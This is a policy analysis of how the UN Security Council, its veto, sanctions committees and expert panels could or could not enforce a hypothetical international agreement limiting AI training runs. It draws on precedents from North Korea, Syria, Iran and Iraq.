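Critics reply that the veto covers far more than war between great powers. The Soviet Union cast 96 vetoes during the Cold War, 37 of which blocked applications for UN membership. Permanent members have also used the veto to protect partners. The veto also does not stop a permanent member from starting a war, as Russia did in 2022. At a General Assembly meeting that year, New Zealand called the veto "undemocratic and anachronistic".

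The defence of the veto is convincing for military action and fairly convincing for severe sanctions, but weak for investigations, because a permanent member could allow an inquiry and still veto any enforcement that followed. In 1945 the powers answered that once the Council had begun to investigate, it could not stop without failing in its responsibilities. But the Council has often looked into a crisis and then done little. This matters a lot for AI, because an investigation is the part of the process most likely to establish what a data centre was doing.

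### A breach by the United States or China

American companies build the strongest public AI models, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. The gap in computing power is wider. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15%. No other country came close. The sample was incomplete and the figures are now old for this field, but if they are roughly right, the two countries together have about nine-tenths of that computing power.

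Suppose the AI agency reports that the United States has refused to let inspectors into a cluster in Texas. The table shows what the Council could do about it.

| Step | Support needed | Could the United States block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a meeting | Nine votes | No |
| Hear the agency's director general | Nine votes | No |
| Open an investigation | Nine votes, probably with no veto | Probably |
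| Recommend under Chapter VI that it admit inspectors | Nine votes, with no veto | Not if the Council treats it as a party to a dispute; in practice, probably yes |
| Issue a presidential statement | Agreement of all fifteen members | Yes, as could any other member |
| Order it to stop, or impose sanctions, under Chapter VII | Nine votes, with no veto | Yes |

China would have the same powers if the cluster were in Inner Mongolia. So the Council could publicise a breach by either country but could not order either to stop. Publicity might have some effect, because a meeting would let the director general present the evidence on the record, and the accused government would have to answer or visibly decline to. Some allies might find it harder to keep cooperating on AI with a government that had shut out inspectors.

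Even without the veto, the Council would struggle to enforce an AI agreement against the United States or China. If the other fourteen members imposed sanctions on the United States, they would have to stop trading with the country that designs most advanced AI chips and issues the main currency of world trade. Sanctions on China would cut them off from the world's largest manufacturer. Many governments would probably ignore the sanctions, and nobody could safely enforce them by military force because both countries have nuclear weapons. These obstacles strongly support the argument that the veto's defenders made in 1945.

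Whether the risk of war justifies tolerating a breach depends on how dangerous the breach is. If a forbidden training run would merely give one country a commercial lead, leaving it unpunished is clearly better than risking a war. Someone who thinks the run could produce an uncontrollable system will see the choice differently, since the harm might reach every country. But that person still needs a response that would work, and a Council order against a nuclear power might create a risk of war without stopping the run.

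The veto may also help bring about an AI agreement. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and senators would probably accept inspections more readily if the Council could never punish the United States. China's leaders may feel the same way. But the veto would also mean unequal treatment, because Norland could face a binding order for conduct that the United States or China could continue. Smaller states accepted unequal treatment in 1945, when the alternative was no UN at all. They might be less willing to accept it over a technology they hope to develop themselves.

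For the United States and China, the two leading AI states, the main deterrent would therefore be each other. If either cheated, the other could leave the treaty and resume large training runs. That threat might keep both in compliance for years, but carrying it out would end the limits the treaty was meant to impose.

### Taiwan's missing seat

Taiwan, the main maker of advanced AI chips, has not been represented at the UN since 1971, when the People's Republic of China took over China's seat and its veto. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of its territory and opposes any arrangement that treats it as a state. An AI agreement that tracked chips would need records from Taiwanese factories, but Taiwan might not be able to sign it.

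The IAEA has dealt with a similar problem for more than fifty years in Taiwan, which is not a member. It still inspects Taiwan's nuclear material under an agreement that also involves the United States. When Taiwan was secretly working towards a nuclear weapon in the 1980s, the United States pressed it to close the programme, and the case never went to the Council. An AI agency could probably arrange inspections in the same way, but it would then rely on the United States to get access and apply pressure, and the United States is one of the two countries it would most need to watch.

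Suppose a Taiwanese factory shipped thousands of undeclared chips to Norland. China would veto any resolution that treated Taiwan as a state, and the United States would probably veto one that called it a province of China. The Council could avoid the issue by naming the factory's owner and banning purchases from it, but if the owner were a large chipmaker, the ban would hurt nearly everyone who voted for it. Disputes over Taiwan can also disrupt unrelated Council business. In January 1997 China vetoed a mission of UN military observers to Guatemala, which recognised Taiwan's government, then let it go ahead ten days later.

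Members could use a procedural vote, which cannot be vetoed, to invite an engineer from the factory to answer questions. China might object that the invitation was a matter of substance, as the Nationalist delegate from Taiwan did in 1950 when the Council invited Beijing. The ruling went against him, and that precedent would now support inviting an engineer from Taiwan.

Taiwan's chip industry also makes it easier for the United States than for China to enforce an agreement. If China broke the agreement, the United States could tighten its export controls, which already restrict the Taiwanese-made chips that China can buy, without asking the Council. If the United States broke it, China would have no comparable way to stop Taiwanese chips from reaching American companies. China could ask for a Council order, which the United States would veto, or put pressure on Taiwan, which could turn a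 dispute about a data centre into a military crisis.

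## Do permanent members also shield their partners?

Few of the countries that might break an AI agreement have a veto, but some have close ties to a country that does. In cases involving wars and weapons programmes, permanent members have often used the veto to protect a partner. They have also voted for harsh sanctions on some of the same partners, so no partner can count on protection. Any conclusion about AI drawn from these cases is an inference.

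### Whom the vetoes have protected

Syria has had the most protection in recent years. Russia has vetoed eighteen draft resolutions about it since its civil war began in 2011, and China joined in ten of those vetoes, according to Security Council Report. The first came on 4 October 2011 and the latest on 11 July 2023, according to *Security Council*, the list of vetoes kept by the UN's Dag Hammarskjöld Library. Five of the drafts concerned aid convoys crossing Syria's borders.

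The veto of 28 February 2017 is probably the closest precedent for an AI case. Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and a joint investigation by the UN and the treaty's inspectorate later concluded that government forces had used chlorine as a weapon. The draft resolution would have imposed sanctions on people and companies linked to Syria's chemical weapons. It won the nine votes it needed, but Russia and China voted against it, so Syria escaped these sanctions despite its treaty membership and the investigators' findings.

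The United States has used its veto mostly to protect Israel. The library lists six American vetoes of drafts on the war in Gaza between 18 October 2023 and 18 September 2025. All fourteen other Council members supported the draft that the United States vetoed in November 2024, according to UN Geneva's *United States vetoes Gaza ceasefire resolution at Security Council* (2024).

On 26 May 2022 China and Russia vetoed sanctions on North Korea for the first time. The other thirteen members voted to cut the country's permitted oil imports after it tested intercontinental missiles. In 2017 China and Russia had voted for a resolution in which the Council said it would restrict oil further if North Korea launched another such missile.

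China and Russia also vetoed two drafts about Iran in 2026. The first, on 7 April, encouraged states to protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran was obstructing during its war with the United States and Israel. The second, on 17 September, would have extended a panel monitoring sanctions on Iran. After the April vote, Iran's delegation thanked China and Russia for their "responsible conduct", according to The Maritime Executive's *Russia and China Veto UN Security Council Resolution on Hormuz Security* (2026).

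Permanent members also use the veto to protect governments that are not close allies. China and Russia vetoed a draft resolution on repression in Myanmar in January 2007 and another imposing sanctions on Zimbabwe's leaders in July 2008, after a violent election. They argued that neither crisis threatened international peace. A permanent member could easily make the same argument about a data centre.

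Permanent members seldom say they are protecting a partner. Before the September 2025 vote on Gaza, the American delegate objected that the draft failed to condemn Hamas, according to Global Issues' *Security Council* (2025). China and Russia said the Hormuz draft could legitimise the use of force without clear limits, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). These objections may be sincere, and a veto can both express a principle and help a partner.

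Russia's veto on Western Sahara on 30 October 2026 is even harder to classify. The United States had proposed a resolution supporting Moroccan sovereignty over the territory, as Lederer (2026) reported in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*. Algeria, which backs the territory's independence movement, buys most of its weapons from Russia. But Russia has also long favoured a referendum there, and the American draft was itself meant to help a partner.

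### When patrons let measures through

Britain, France and the United States partly shielded apartheid South Africa from Council action. They had strong economic ties with it and jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and its occupation of Namibia between 1974 and 1981, Security Council Report found. On 31 October 1977 they vetoed three drafts. Four days later they voted for a mandatory arms embargo, which did not affect most of their trade and investment there.

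China and Russia went further with Iran and North Korea. They voted for all four rounds of sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, and for all ten sanctions resolutions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017.

One reason was that a nuclear test is hard to excuse or deny. China was much less helpful when the evidence was open to dispute. In March 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean warship Cheonan and killed 46 sailors. A South Korean-led investigation blamed a North Korean torpedo, but North Korea denied it and China would not endorse the finding. More than three months later, the Council issued a statement that condemned the attack without saying who had carried it out.

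Patrons also bargained for exemptions. Russia was building Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr, and the Council's first sanctions on Iran, in 2006, let that work continue. When the Council restricted North Korean coal exports in March 2016, it allowed sales for "livelihood purposes". China bought nearly all the coal, and its imports rose that year to about 22 million tonnes. The Council set a firm cap in November, but Russia could still ship its own coal through a North Korean port.

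Some of the bargaining took place outside the Council. In May 2010, less than three weeks before the Council adopted its strongest sanctions on Iran, the United States lifted its own sanctions on Russia's state arms exporter. The new UN arms ban also left out the air-defence missiles that Russia had agreed to sell Iran, although Russia cancelled the sale a few months later.

The political scientist Erik Voeten proposed another explanation in 2001, based on a mathematical model of bargaining in the Council. If a powerful state can credibly threaten to act alone, a veto holder may accept a compromise to keep some influence over the outcome. Syria fits this explanation well. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States prepared air strikes. Russia then negotiated a plan with Washington to destroy Syria's chemical weapons. The Council unanimously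 made the plan binding but left any penalties to a later vote, so Russia and China were still able to veto sanctions in 2017.

These conditions often occurred together, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered. In September 2017, for example, North Korea had just tested its most powerful bomb, Donald Trump was threatening war, and the new sanctions let China keep supplying crude oil at the existing level.

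The United States has sometimes allowed the Council to criticise Israel, but it has never allowed sanctions. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, American and Iraqi diplomats agreed on a resolution that condemned the raid and asked Israel to open its nuclear sites to the IAEA. The resolution contained no penalties and passed unanimously, but Israel ignored the request. The United States abstained on a resolution against Israeli settlements in December 2016 and on one demanding a ceasefire in Gaza in March 2024, which allowed both to pass.

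China and Russia treated Iran in much the same way in March 2026. They abstained on a resolution condemning Iran's attacks on its Gulf neighbours, which passed by 13 votes to none, as Lederer and Amiri (2026) reported in *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution*. The resolution called Iran's conduct in the Strait of Hormuz a threat to peace but imposed no sanctions. China had partners on both sides, since the Gulf states sell it much of its oil.

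### Why the cooperation ended

Permanent members now use the veto more often on many subjects. According to Security Council Report, they vetoed 37 drafts between 2015 and 2024, compared with 30 in the previous twenty-five years, so the annual rate roughly tripled. The Council adopted 84% of its resolutions unanimously between 2014 and 2023, but 61% in 2025 and eight of fourteen in the first half of 2026. Explanations that concern only Iran or North Korea therefore can't account for the whole change.

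Libya was an early cause. In March 2011 China and Russia abstained on a resolution authorising force to protect Libyan civilians, and the NATO air campaign that followed helped rebels overthrow the government. Both countries felt NATO had gone far beyond the resolution, and Russia cited Libya when it cast its first veto on Syria that October. But their cooperation over North Korea lasted until 2017, so Libya cannot be the full explanation.

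The American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 gave them a further grievance. Defending the September 2026 veto in the General Assembly, China's delegate, Sun Lei, blamed that withdrawal and two rounds of American strikes during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). China would have had other reasons to oppose the United States by then, but the complaint matters for AI agreements because a patron has less reason to vote for sanctions if it expects the other side to abandon whatever deal they produce.

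Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has needed Iran and North Korea in a way that it did not in 2010. It has bought drones from Iran and shells from North Korea, and North Korean troops have fought on its side.

The Council's response to North Korea's missile launches suggests that relations among the powers mattered more than what North Korea did. The Council unanimously added sanctions after North Korea launched an intercontinental missile in November 2017, but China and Russia vetoed further sanctions after it launched more of them in 2022. The comparison is imperfect, because the 2017 launch came less than three months after a nuclear test, and by 2022 the Council had fewer sanctions left to add. North Korea has not tested a nuclear weapon since 2017, so nobody knows whether China and Russia would still support new sanctions after another test.

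### Weaker texts and ignored sanctions

A permanent member can shield a partner in ways that don't appear in counts of vetoes. It can weaken a draft resolution during negotiations, or let sanctions pass and then fail to apply them.

Bahrain's first draft of the 2026 Hormuz resolution authorised "all necessary means", the UN's usual wording for military force. After China, France and Russia objected, Bahrain limited this to defensive means, Lederer and Amiri reported. It then removed the authorisation and dropped the waters next to the strait from the draft. The final version only "strongly encourages" states to coordinate their defensive efforts, but China and Russia still vetoed it. A separate draft on clearing mines from the strait reportedly had 138 co-sponsors, but it never went to a vote because China and Russia had concerns about it.

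A permanent member with enough support on the Council may not need its veto to shield a partner. On 11 March 2026 a Russian draft on the same war won only four votes, with the United States and Latvia against and nine members abstaining. Dawn's *US vetoes Russian UNSC resolution on Iran war* (2026) called this an American veto, but the draft had too few votes to pass anyway.

Permanent members can also shield a partner by voting for sanctions and then failing to apply them. This is harder to detect than a veto and in some ways more useful to the patron, which can take credit for its vote. In 1968 the United States voted for a trade ban on Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, where a white minority government had seized independence from Britain. Three years later the US Congress passed a law that allowed imports of Rhodesian chrome. By outside estimates, Russia delivered more than a million barrels of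 refined oil to North Korea in 2024, over twice the yearly limit it had voted for in 2017.

China and Russia protected their partner Iran by refusing to accept the revived sanctions on it, which also made sanctions on unrelated states harder to run. Council members agree on the chairs of all their committees as a package, so every sanctions committee went without a chair throughout the first half of 2026, according to Security Council Report.

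For AI, a permanent member's failure to enforce sanctions could matter more than its veto. China or the United States could vote to ban chip sales to a partner and then assign few customs officers to enforce the ban. Advanced chips are small and valuable, and a few thousand would fit in a couple of dozen shipping containers or fewer, so a lax patron could undo much of the ban without openly breaking it.

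### Which states could host a forbidden training run?

The most obvious hosts are countries with large data centres and a close relationship with Washington or Beijing. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. That November the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to an Emirati company, and the same number to a Saudi company. Each chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H100. At the efficiency assumed for the sample clause, 35,000 of them could reach the clause's limit of 10²⁵ operations in under four days.

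No such agreement exists, and nothing suggests that either country plans to break one. They matter here because each has the means to do so and a patron that might object to punishing it.

China has fewer partners of this kind. As of 2025, Huawei, its main maker of AI chips, exported few because it struggled to meet demand at home. Some Chinese companies rented American chips abroad. In March 2025 four Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train models on rented Nvidia servers there. If a training run like that broke an AI agreement, the United States could pressure the data centre's owner by threatening its chip supply, while China could veto any sanctions on Malaysia.

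A patron could gain a lot from protecting a host. Its companies may own or rent the data centre and want the model trained there. It could obtain research that the agreement forbids at home while denying responsibility. Protection would also give the host a reason not to buy from the patron's rival.

The risks to the patron could be larger. It would have a powerful model in a country it doesn't control, where spies might steal it or the government might refuse to share it. Its rival could respond by protecting a host country of its own, and the agreement might collapse. If the danger were that people could lose control of the system, the patron would be at risk like everyone else.

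So the patron might veto sanctions but stop the run in private. A government that supplies the chips can threaten to withhold replacements and the next generation, which might work faster than a Council order. But earlier American governments used this kind of pressure selectively. In the 1980s they made Taiwan close its nuclear weapons programme but kept sending aid to Pakistan, despite strong evidence that it was working on a bomb, because they needed its help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Other governments would also have to take the patron's word that the run had stopped, unless inspectors were allowed in.

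China's voting record adds some uncertainty. China has not vetoed a draft alone since 1999, and Russia has joined every Chinese veto since 2007. If Russia had no interest in the host, China would have to choose between vetoing alone and abstaining. It might well veto alone for an important partner.

A state without a patron is much more exposed. In December 2009 the Council imposed an arms embargo and travel bans on Eritrea, accusing it of arming Somali militants. Only Libya voted against the measures, and China abstained. The sanctions lasted almost nine years. Norland could expect similar treatment, but it might find a protector late, as Zimbabwe did in 2008.

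The table applies these precedents to a breach of an AI agreement. The outcomes are inferences that assume relations between the powers are about as bad as they were in 2026. Britain, France and Russia would fall in the same row as the leading AI states, since each could veto an order against itself.

| Violator | Likely Council outcome | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI state (the United States or China) | A public meeting, but no binding order or sanctions | Only its own consent |
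| A partner of a permanent member | Delay and a weakened text, perhaps with a condemnation; sanctions are unlikely, and the patron might not apply them | Obvious harm, exemptions for the patron's trade, or a bargain between the powers |
| A state with no patron, such as Norland | A binding demand and then sanctions, if nine members accept the evidence; possibly too late to stop the run | A permanent member that dislikes the precedent or finds a use for the state |

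## Could expert panels monitor AI compliance, and what ends them?

If the Council banned chip sales to Norland, someone would have to check whether exporters were complying. The AI agency's inspectors could check what treaty members did with their own chips, but a smuggler might work from a country that never joined the treaty. The Council relies on committees of diplomats to oversee its existing sanctions, and most of these committees have a small team of investigators, usually called a panel of experts. No such panel exists for AI, so this section's evidence comes from weapons cases, mainly North Korea and Syria.

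### How a committee and its panel divide the work

Every Council member sits on every sanctions committee. The committee on North Korea chooses which people and companies to blacklist, rules on exemption requests, examines reports from governments, and reports to the Council every ninety days, according to Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 DPRK Sanctions Committee (2006)* (2024). It decides by consensus, so each of its fifteen members has something like a veto.

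The committee does much of its business in writing. The chair circulates a proposal, such as freezing a shipping company's assets, and it passes if no member objects within five working days, or as few as two in an urgent case. A member that wants more time can place a hold on the proposal, normally for up to six months, and can ask for another three in extraordinary circumstances, according to Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 Democratic People’s Republic of Korea Sanctions Committee*. If a committee on Norland had the same rules, one member could delay blacklisting a chip smuggler for nine months, long enough for three ninety-day training runs.

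Diplomats in New York can't easily trace ships or shell companies, so in the 1990s the Council began hiring experts to do it. In March 2000 a panel on Angola publicly named companies and sitting heads of state that it accused of helping a rebel movement evade sanctions, and it became the model for later panels (Kapoor, *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees*, 2024). By June 2024 the Council had fourteen sets of sanctions, and nine expert bodies monitored ten of them.

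Panel members are independent specialists in fields such as finance, shipping or missiles. UN officials draw up a list of candidates and send it to the committee, where any member can reject a name without giving a reason. One of Kapoor's interviewees said the objections usually come from permanent members. Successful candidates work as consultants, usually on one-year contracts, without paid leave or medical insurance.

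An AI panel might have particular trouble recruiting. Many of the people who understand large training runs work for American or Chinese companies, which pay far more than the UN does. The United States and China could also each reject candidates who had worked for the other's companies, such as Huawei or OpenAI.

Panels cannot compel anyone to testify or hand over documents. They write to governments and companies, visit places that will admit them, interview suspected smugglers and search public records. They also have no fixed standard of proof. Kapoor cites a former panel member who described the standard as close to a preponderance of evidence, meaning that a claim is more likely true than not. The UN's lawyers reportedly advise panels to confirm each allegation with two independent sources. A criminal court would require much more, but prosecutors have sometimes used panel reports to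 start their own investigations.

The panel then reports to the committee or the Council. It may recommend people to blacklist, but the committee decides whether to list them. The Council typically reconsiders each panel's mandate once a year. Renewal is a substantive decision, so a permanent member can veto it.

### The North Korea panel and the inspectors in Iraq

The Council created the North Korea panel in 2009, in the resolution it passed after the country's second nuclear test. It began with seven experts and later had eight: one from each permanent member of the Council, one each from Japan and South Korea, and one from elsewhere. The panel normally wrote two reports a year.

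The panel never got into North Korea, so it relied mostly on evidence from outside the country. In July 2013 Panama stopped a North Korean freighter, the Chong Chon Gang, on its way from Cuba. Panamanian officials found two fighter jets and parts for missile systems under more than 200,000 sacks of sugar. The panel's experts examined the cargo, traced the ship's management to Ocean Maritime Management and concluded that the shipment broke the arms embargo. The sanctions committee blacklisted the company in July 2014.

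The panel also exposed front companies. In 2016 a government intercepted 45 boxes of military radio equipment on their way from China to Eritrea. The boxes carried the brand of Glocom, which advertised from Malaysia, and the panel reported that North Koreans ran it through companies and agents in several countries. Later reports covered hacking and the transfer of oil from tankers to North Korean ships at sea. In its last full report, in March 2024, the panel said it was investigating 58 suspected cyberattacks, worth about $3 billion, on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023.

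These were good results for eight people without legal powers, but their work depended on governments that often ignored them. Kapoor notes that, according to the panel's own 2016 report, states had not answered about 40% of its requests. Permanent members also interfered with what the panel published. China blocked the release of a report in 2011. In 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressing the panel to remove evidence of Russian violations from a report. The United States then blocked the altered version, and the UN never officially published it.

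UN inspectors in Iraq had much greater powers. The Council ordered Iraq to disarm in 1991 and created a Special Commission to deal with chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with nuclear work. The inspectors could enter any site, copy documents, interview scientists, install cameras and fly over the country in helicopters. In September 1991 Iraqi guards held one team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not give up papers about the nuclear programme, but it left with them. By 1998 the Commission had supervised the destruction of 48 missiles and about 38,000 chemical munitions. Even so, Iraq hid its biological weapons programme from the inspectors until 1995. The Commission also lost much of its credibility when it emerged that American intelligence had used it to spy on Saddam Hussein's government. Its inspectors left in December 1998,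 just before American and British air strikes, and a successor body worked in Iraq from November 2002 until the invasion of March 2003.

### What could an AI panel see?

A panel on Norland would probably have the powers of the North Korea panel rather than those of the Commission in Iraq. It would probably be most useful for tracing chip shipments. This is fairly similar to tracing missile parts, because servers have serial numbers, manufacturers know their first buyers, and customs offices record what crosses a border.

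Chips are hard to trace after the first sale. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million that probably contained advanced Nvidia chips. Investigators could show that the servers had gone on to Malaysia, but ministers could not say at the time whether they had stayed there. A panel tracing chips to Norland would face the same problem in every country that did not answer its letters.

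Cloud contracts might be easier to monitor. At the speed assumed for the sample clause, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about seven million H100 chip-hours. At $2 or $3 an hour, a typical price in 2025, that would cost between $14 million and $21 million. An auditor would notice a film studio with six employees paying that much. Norland could split the order among ten front companies, but each would need a bank account, a director and an address, and investigators found Glocom by following details like these. The cloud provider would have to cooperate, though, and it might refuse to do so to protect customer privacy.

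Electricity use shows less. Analysts can find the largest AI data centres, which use hundreds of megawatts, by looking for cooling equipment and electrical substations in satellite images. A cluster like the one in Norland's smelter would not stand out in that way. Even with meter readings, a panel could tell only that machines were busy, not whether they were training a model, answering users' questions or rendering films.

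A panel could see almost nothing of the model itself. A model with a trillion weights (the numbers that training produces), stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive smaller than a passport. The panel could watch Norland's ports for years without learning that somebody had carried the drive abroad.

Outsiders also could not see the algorithms. If Norland's engineers found a way to train an equally capable model with half the computation, a panel that had correctly counted the missing chips would still underestimate what Norland could build. To learn what was happening inside a closed site, the panel would need an informant, intelligence from a government or the right to enter.

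A panel would be more useful for enforcing a chip ban over several years than for catching a training run in progress. Two reports a year would be too slow to catch a run, although a panel can also send the committee a short report on a single incident.

The Center on International Cooperation recommends using the Council's existing expert bodies to monitor violations that involve technology. This could help in countries already under sanctions, but no existing panel would cover Norland. The North Korea panel, which no longer exists, would have been a natural place to start because it had experience with hackers and smuggled electronics.

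### How Russia closed the Syria investigation

The investigation of chemical attacks in Syria is a closer parallel to a disputed training run, because the central question was who had done it. The existing fact-finding mission of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could establish only whether an attack had involved chemical weapons. In August 2015 the Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, staffed by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible. Russia supported its creation, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*.

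By October 2016 the team had attributed three chlorine attacks to Syrian government forces and one mustard gas attack to the Islamic State group. The Council still renewed the team's mandate that November, but late. A year later, Uruguay's ambassador recalled that the team had been unable to work for about six months and that many experienced staff had left, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*.

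The next renewal was due by 17 November 2017. The team was due to report on 26 October on a sarin attack that had killed more than eighty people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The United States put a one-year extension to the vote on 24 October. Russia proposed waiting until 7 November so that members could read the report first, but lost the procedural vote by eight to four, with three abstentions. It then vetoed the extension. Two days later the team reported that the Syrian government was responsible for the attack.

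The Council tried three more times in the following weeks:

| Date in 2017 | Draft | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | American, for one year | 11 | Russia, Bolivia | China, Kazakhstan |
| 16 November | American, for one year, with changes | 11 | Russia, Bolivia | China, Egypt |
| 16 November | Russian, put forward by Bolivia | 4 | 7, including the United States, Britain and France | Egypt, Ethiopia, Japan, Senegal |
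| 17 November | Japanese, for thirty days | 12 | Russia, Bolivia | China |

Russia vetoed all three drafts that had enough votes to pass. Its own draft fell five votes short, so it failed without a veto. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions*, the Russian draft would have expressed regret over the lack of site visits and a full chain of custody for the evidence, and would have sent investigators to Khan Shaykhun and the Shayrat airbase.

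The complaint about site visits had some merit. The investigators had not gone to Khan Shaykhun, citing the danger and the time that had passed. Egypt and China also wanted better methods. But Japan's draft would have given the Council thirty more days and asked the Secretary-General to propose a structure and methods for the team within twenty days, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017). Russia replied that it had already ruled out a short technical extension and would accept one only if it corrected fundamental flaws. A government mainly concerned with methods could have accepted Japan's offer without giving up much. By Sweden's count, some sixty alleged attacks were still awaiting investigation when the mandate ran out at midnight.

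An AI panel would be open to the same criticism. If Norland refused entry to the smelter, investigators would have to rely on shipping records, satellite images and an electrician's account. Norland's protector could then object that nobody had visited the site.

### How the North Korea panel ended

The Council renewed the North Korea panel's mandate every year through March 2023. By the following spring, the panel was examining reports that North Korea was supplying Russia with weapons for the war in Ukraine, which would break sanctions that Russia had voted for. Russia wanted the Council to review the sanctions themselves every year, but the United States would not agree. The Council postponed the renewal vote scheduled for 22 March 2024 so that talks could continue, but the talks produced no new text, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts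 Mandate Renewal* (2024).

On 28 March, thirteen members voted to extend the panel's mandate for another year, Russia voted against and China abstained. Associated Press (2024) reported that Western governments accused Russia of protecting its arms purchases. Russia's ambassador argued that the sanctions were out of date and that the panel had come to serve Western interests.

The timing favours the Western explanation, though both motives may have been real. Russia had accepted the panel for fourteen years and closed it when the panel began investigating Russia. *Russia's Veto* (2024), an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the veto as arguably the third step in a systematic effort to undermine the sanctions.

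The mandate expired on 30 April. In its last days, the panel sent the committee a report on a missile that had hit the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv in January. Three panel members had examined the missile's debris and identified it as a North Korean ballistic missile.

The sanctions remain in force, and the committee still operates. On 13 November 2026 it amended one entry on its blacklist, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). The committee can still update its records, but it no longer has its own investigators to bring it new cases.

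The effect on smuggling is harder to measure. The Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights, a group in Seoul, counted large ships in satellite images of five North Korean ports and found 3,756 in 2025, up from 783 in 2019. Sanctioned vessels also made as many as 25 visits to foreign ports in 2025, up from four in 2019, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). The ship count includes lawful cargo, and the comparison starts five years before the panel closed. Over the same period North Korea closed its borders because of the pandemic, reopened them, and became a military ally of Russia, so the end of the panel probably explains only part of the increase.

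### What replaced them

Governments have set up three bodies that do some of the same work without needing the Council's permission. The General Assembly created one of them, its evidence body for Syria, before the veto that closed the Joint Investigative Mechanism.

| Body | How it began | What it does | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly's evidence body for Syria | Assembly vote of December 2016: 105 for, 15 against, 52 abstaining | Collects evidence of serious crimes and prepares files for courts | A court of its own; access to Syria before December 2024 |
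| Chemical weapons watchdog's attribution team | Vote of the treaty's members in June 2018: 82 for, 24 against | Identifies who carried out chemical attacks in Syria | A Council mandate; access to the attack sites under the Assad government |
| Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team | Agreement among eleven states in October 2024 | Publishes reports on violations of the North Korea sanctions | A UN mandate; China, Russia and any developing country as members |

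The watchdog's attribution team has come closest to replacing what was lost. It has about ten staff and names a person or group when it has reasonable grounds to believe they were responsible. In its first four reports, published between 2020 and 2024, it attributed five attacks to the Syrian air force and one to Islamic State. Syria refused to deal with it, so the investigators relied on witnesses, laboratory results, satellite images and munition fragments.

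Russia argued that the watchdog's members had exceeded their treaty, which does not mention assigning blame for attacks, and that only the Council could give anyone this task. Most members disagreed, and in November 2018 they voted 99 to 27 for the budget that funded the team. In April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for gassing civilians. The team's reports have not led to any Council sanctions.

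The Assembly's body, formally the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism, stores evidence and shares it with prosecutors in countries whose courts can try crimes committed in Syria. Those prosecutors have sent it hundreds of requests. Unlike the attribution team, it does not publicly name culprits. Russia said the Assembly had no right to create the Mechanism, and Syria kept it out of the country.

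The evidence became more valuable when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities met the head of the Assembly's body in Damascus that month and admitted chemical weapons inspectors in 2025. An AI agreement might benefit from a similar archive, because power logs and training records are easy to delete, and a government that protects a company today may later lose office. But an archive can't stop a training run, and the evidence may go unused for years.

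The Monitoring Team on North Korea has the weakest legal standing of the three, because it is only a group of governments that publish together. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The second, that October, covered hacking and remote IT work. It found that North Korea had stolen at least $1.65 billion between January and September 2025, mostly from a single cryptocurrency exchange, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), published by the North Korea website 38 North, called the second report one of the most comprehensive overviews of the country's cyber activity.

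The third report, MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), came out on 16 September 2026. It estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans are working abroad in at least seventeen countries, and that they earned their government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. All but about a thousand are in China and Russia. The high estimate of the number of workers is nearly three times the low one, which suggests that the team can check little in those two countries. The team draws on public sources and its members' information, and outsiders can't examine the intelligence behind the figures.

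Before publication, the team notified 35 countries and offered to include any substantive new information they sent. This is a sensible substitute for the UN panel's official letters. The team also has a clear advantage over the panel because China and Russia can't delay or edit its reports. But the team has published three reports in almost two years, each on a single subject, whereas the panel covered all the sanctions twice a year.

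Some Council members feel that the team lacks the authority of a body with a Council mandate, according to Security Council Report. North Korea called it a "ghost group", according to Hou's *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* (2026). North Korea also rejected the UN panel's findings, so its opinion matters little here. Doubts among governments that accepted the panel are more damaging, because the sanctions depend on those governments' ports and banks. The eleven states themselves asked the Council in September to restore the panel at its old strength, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026).

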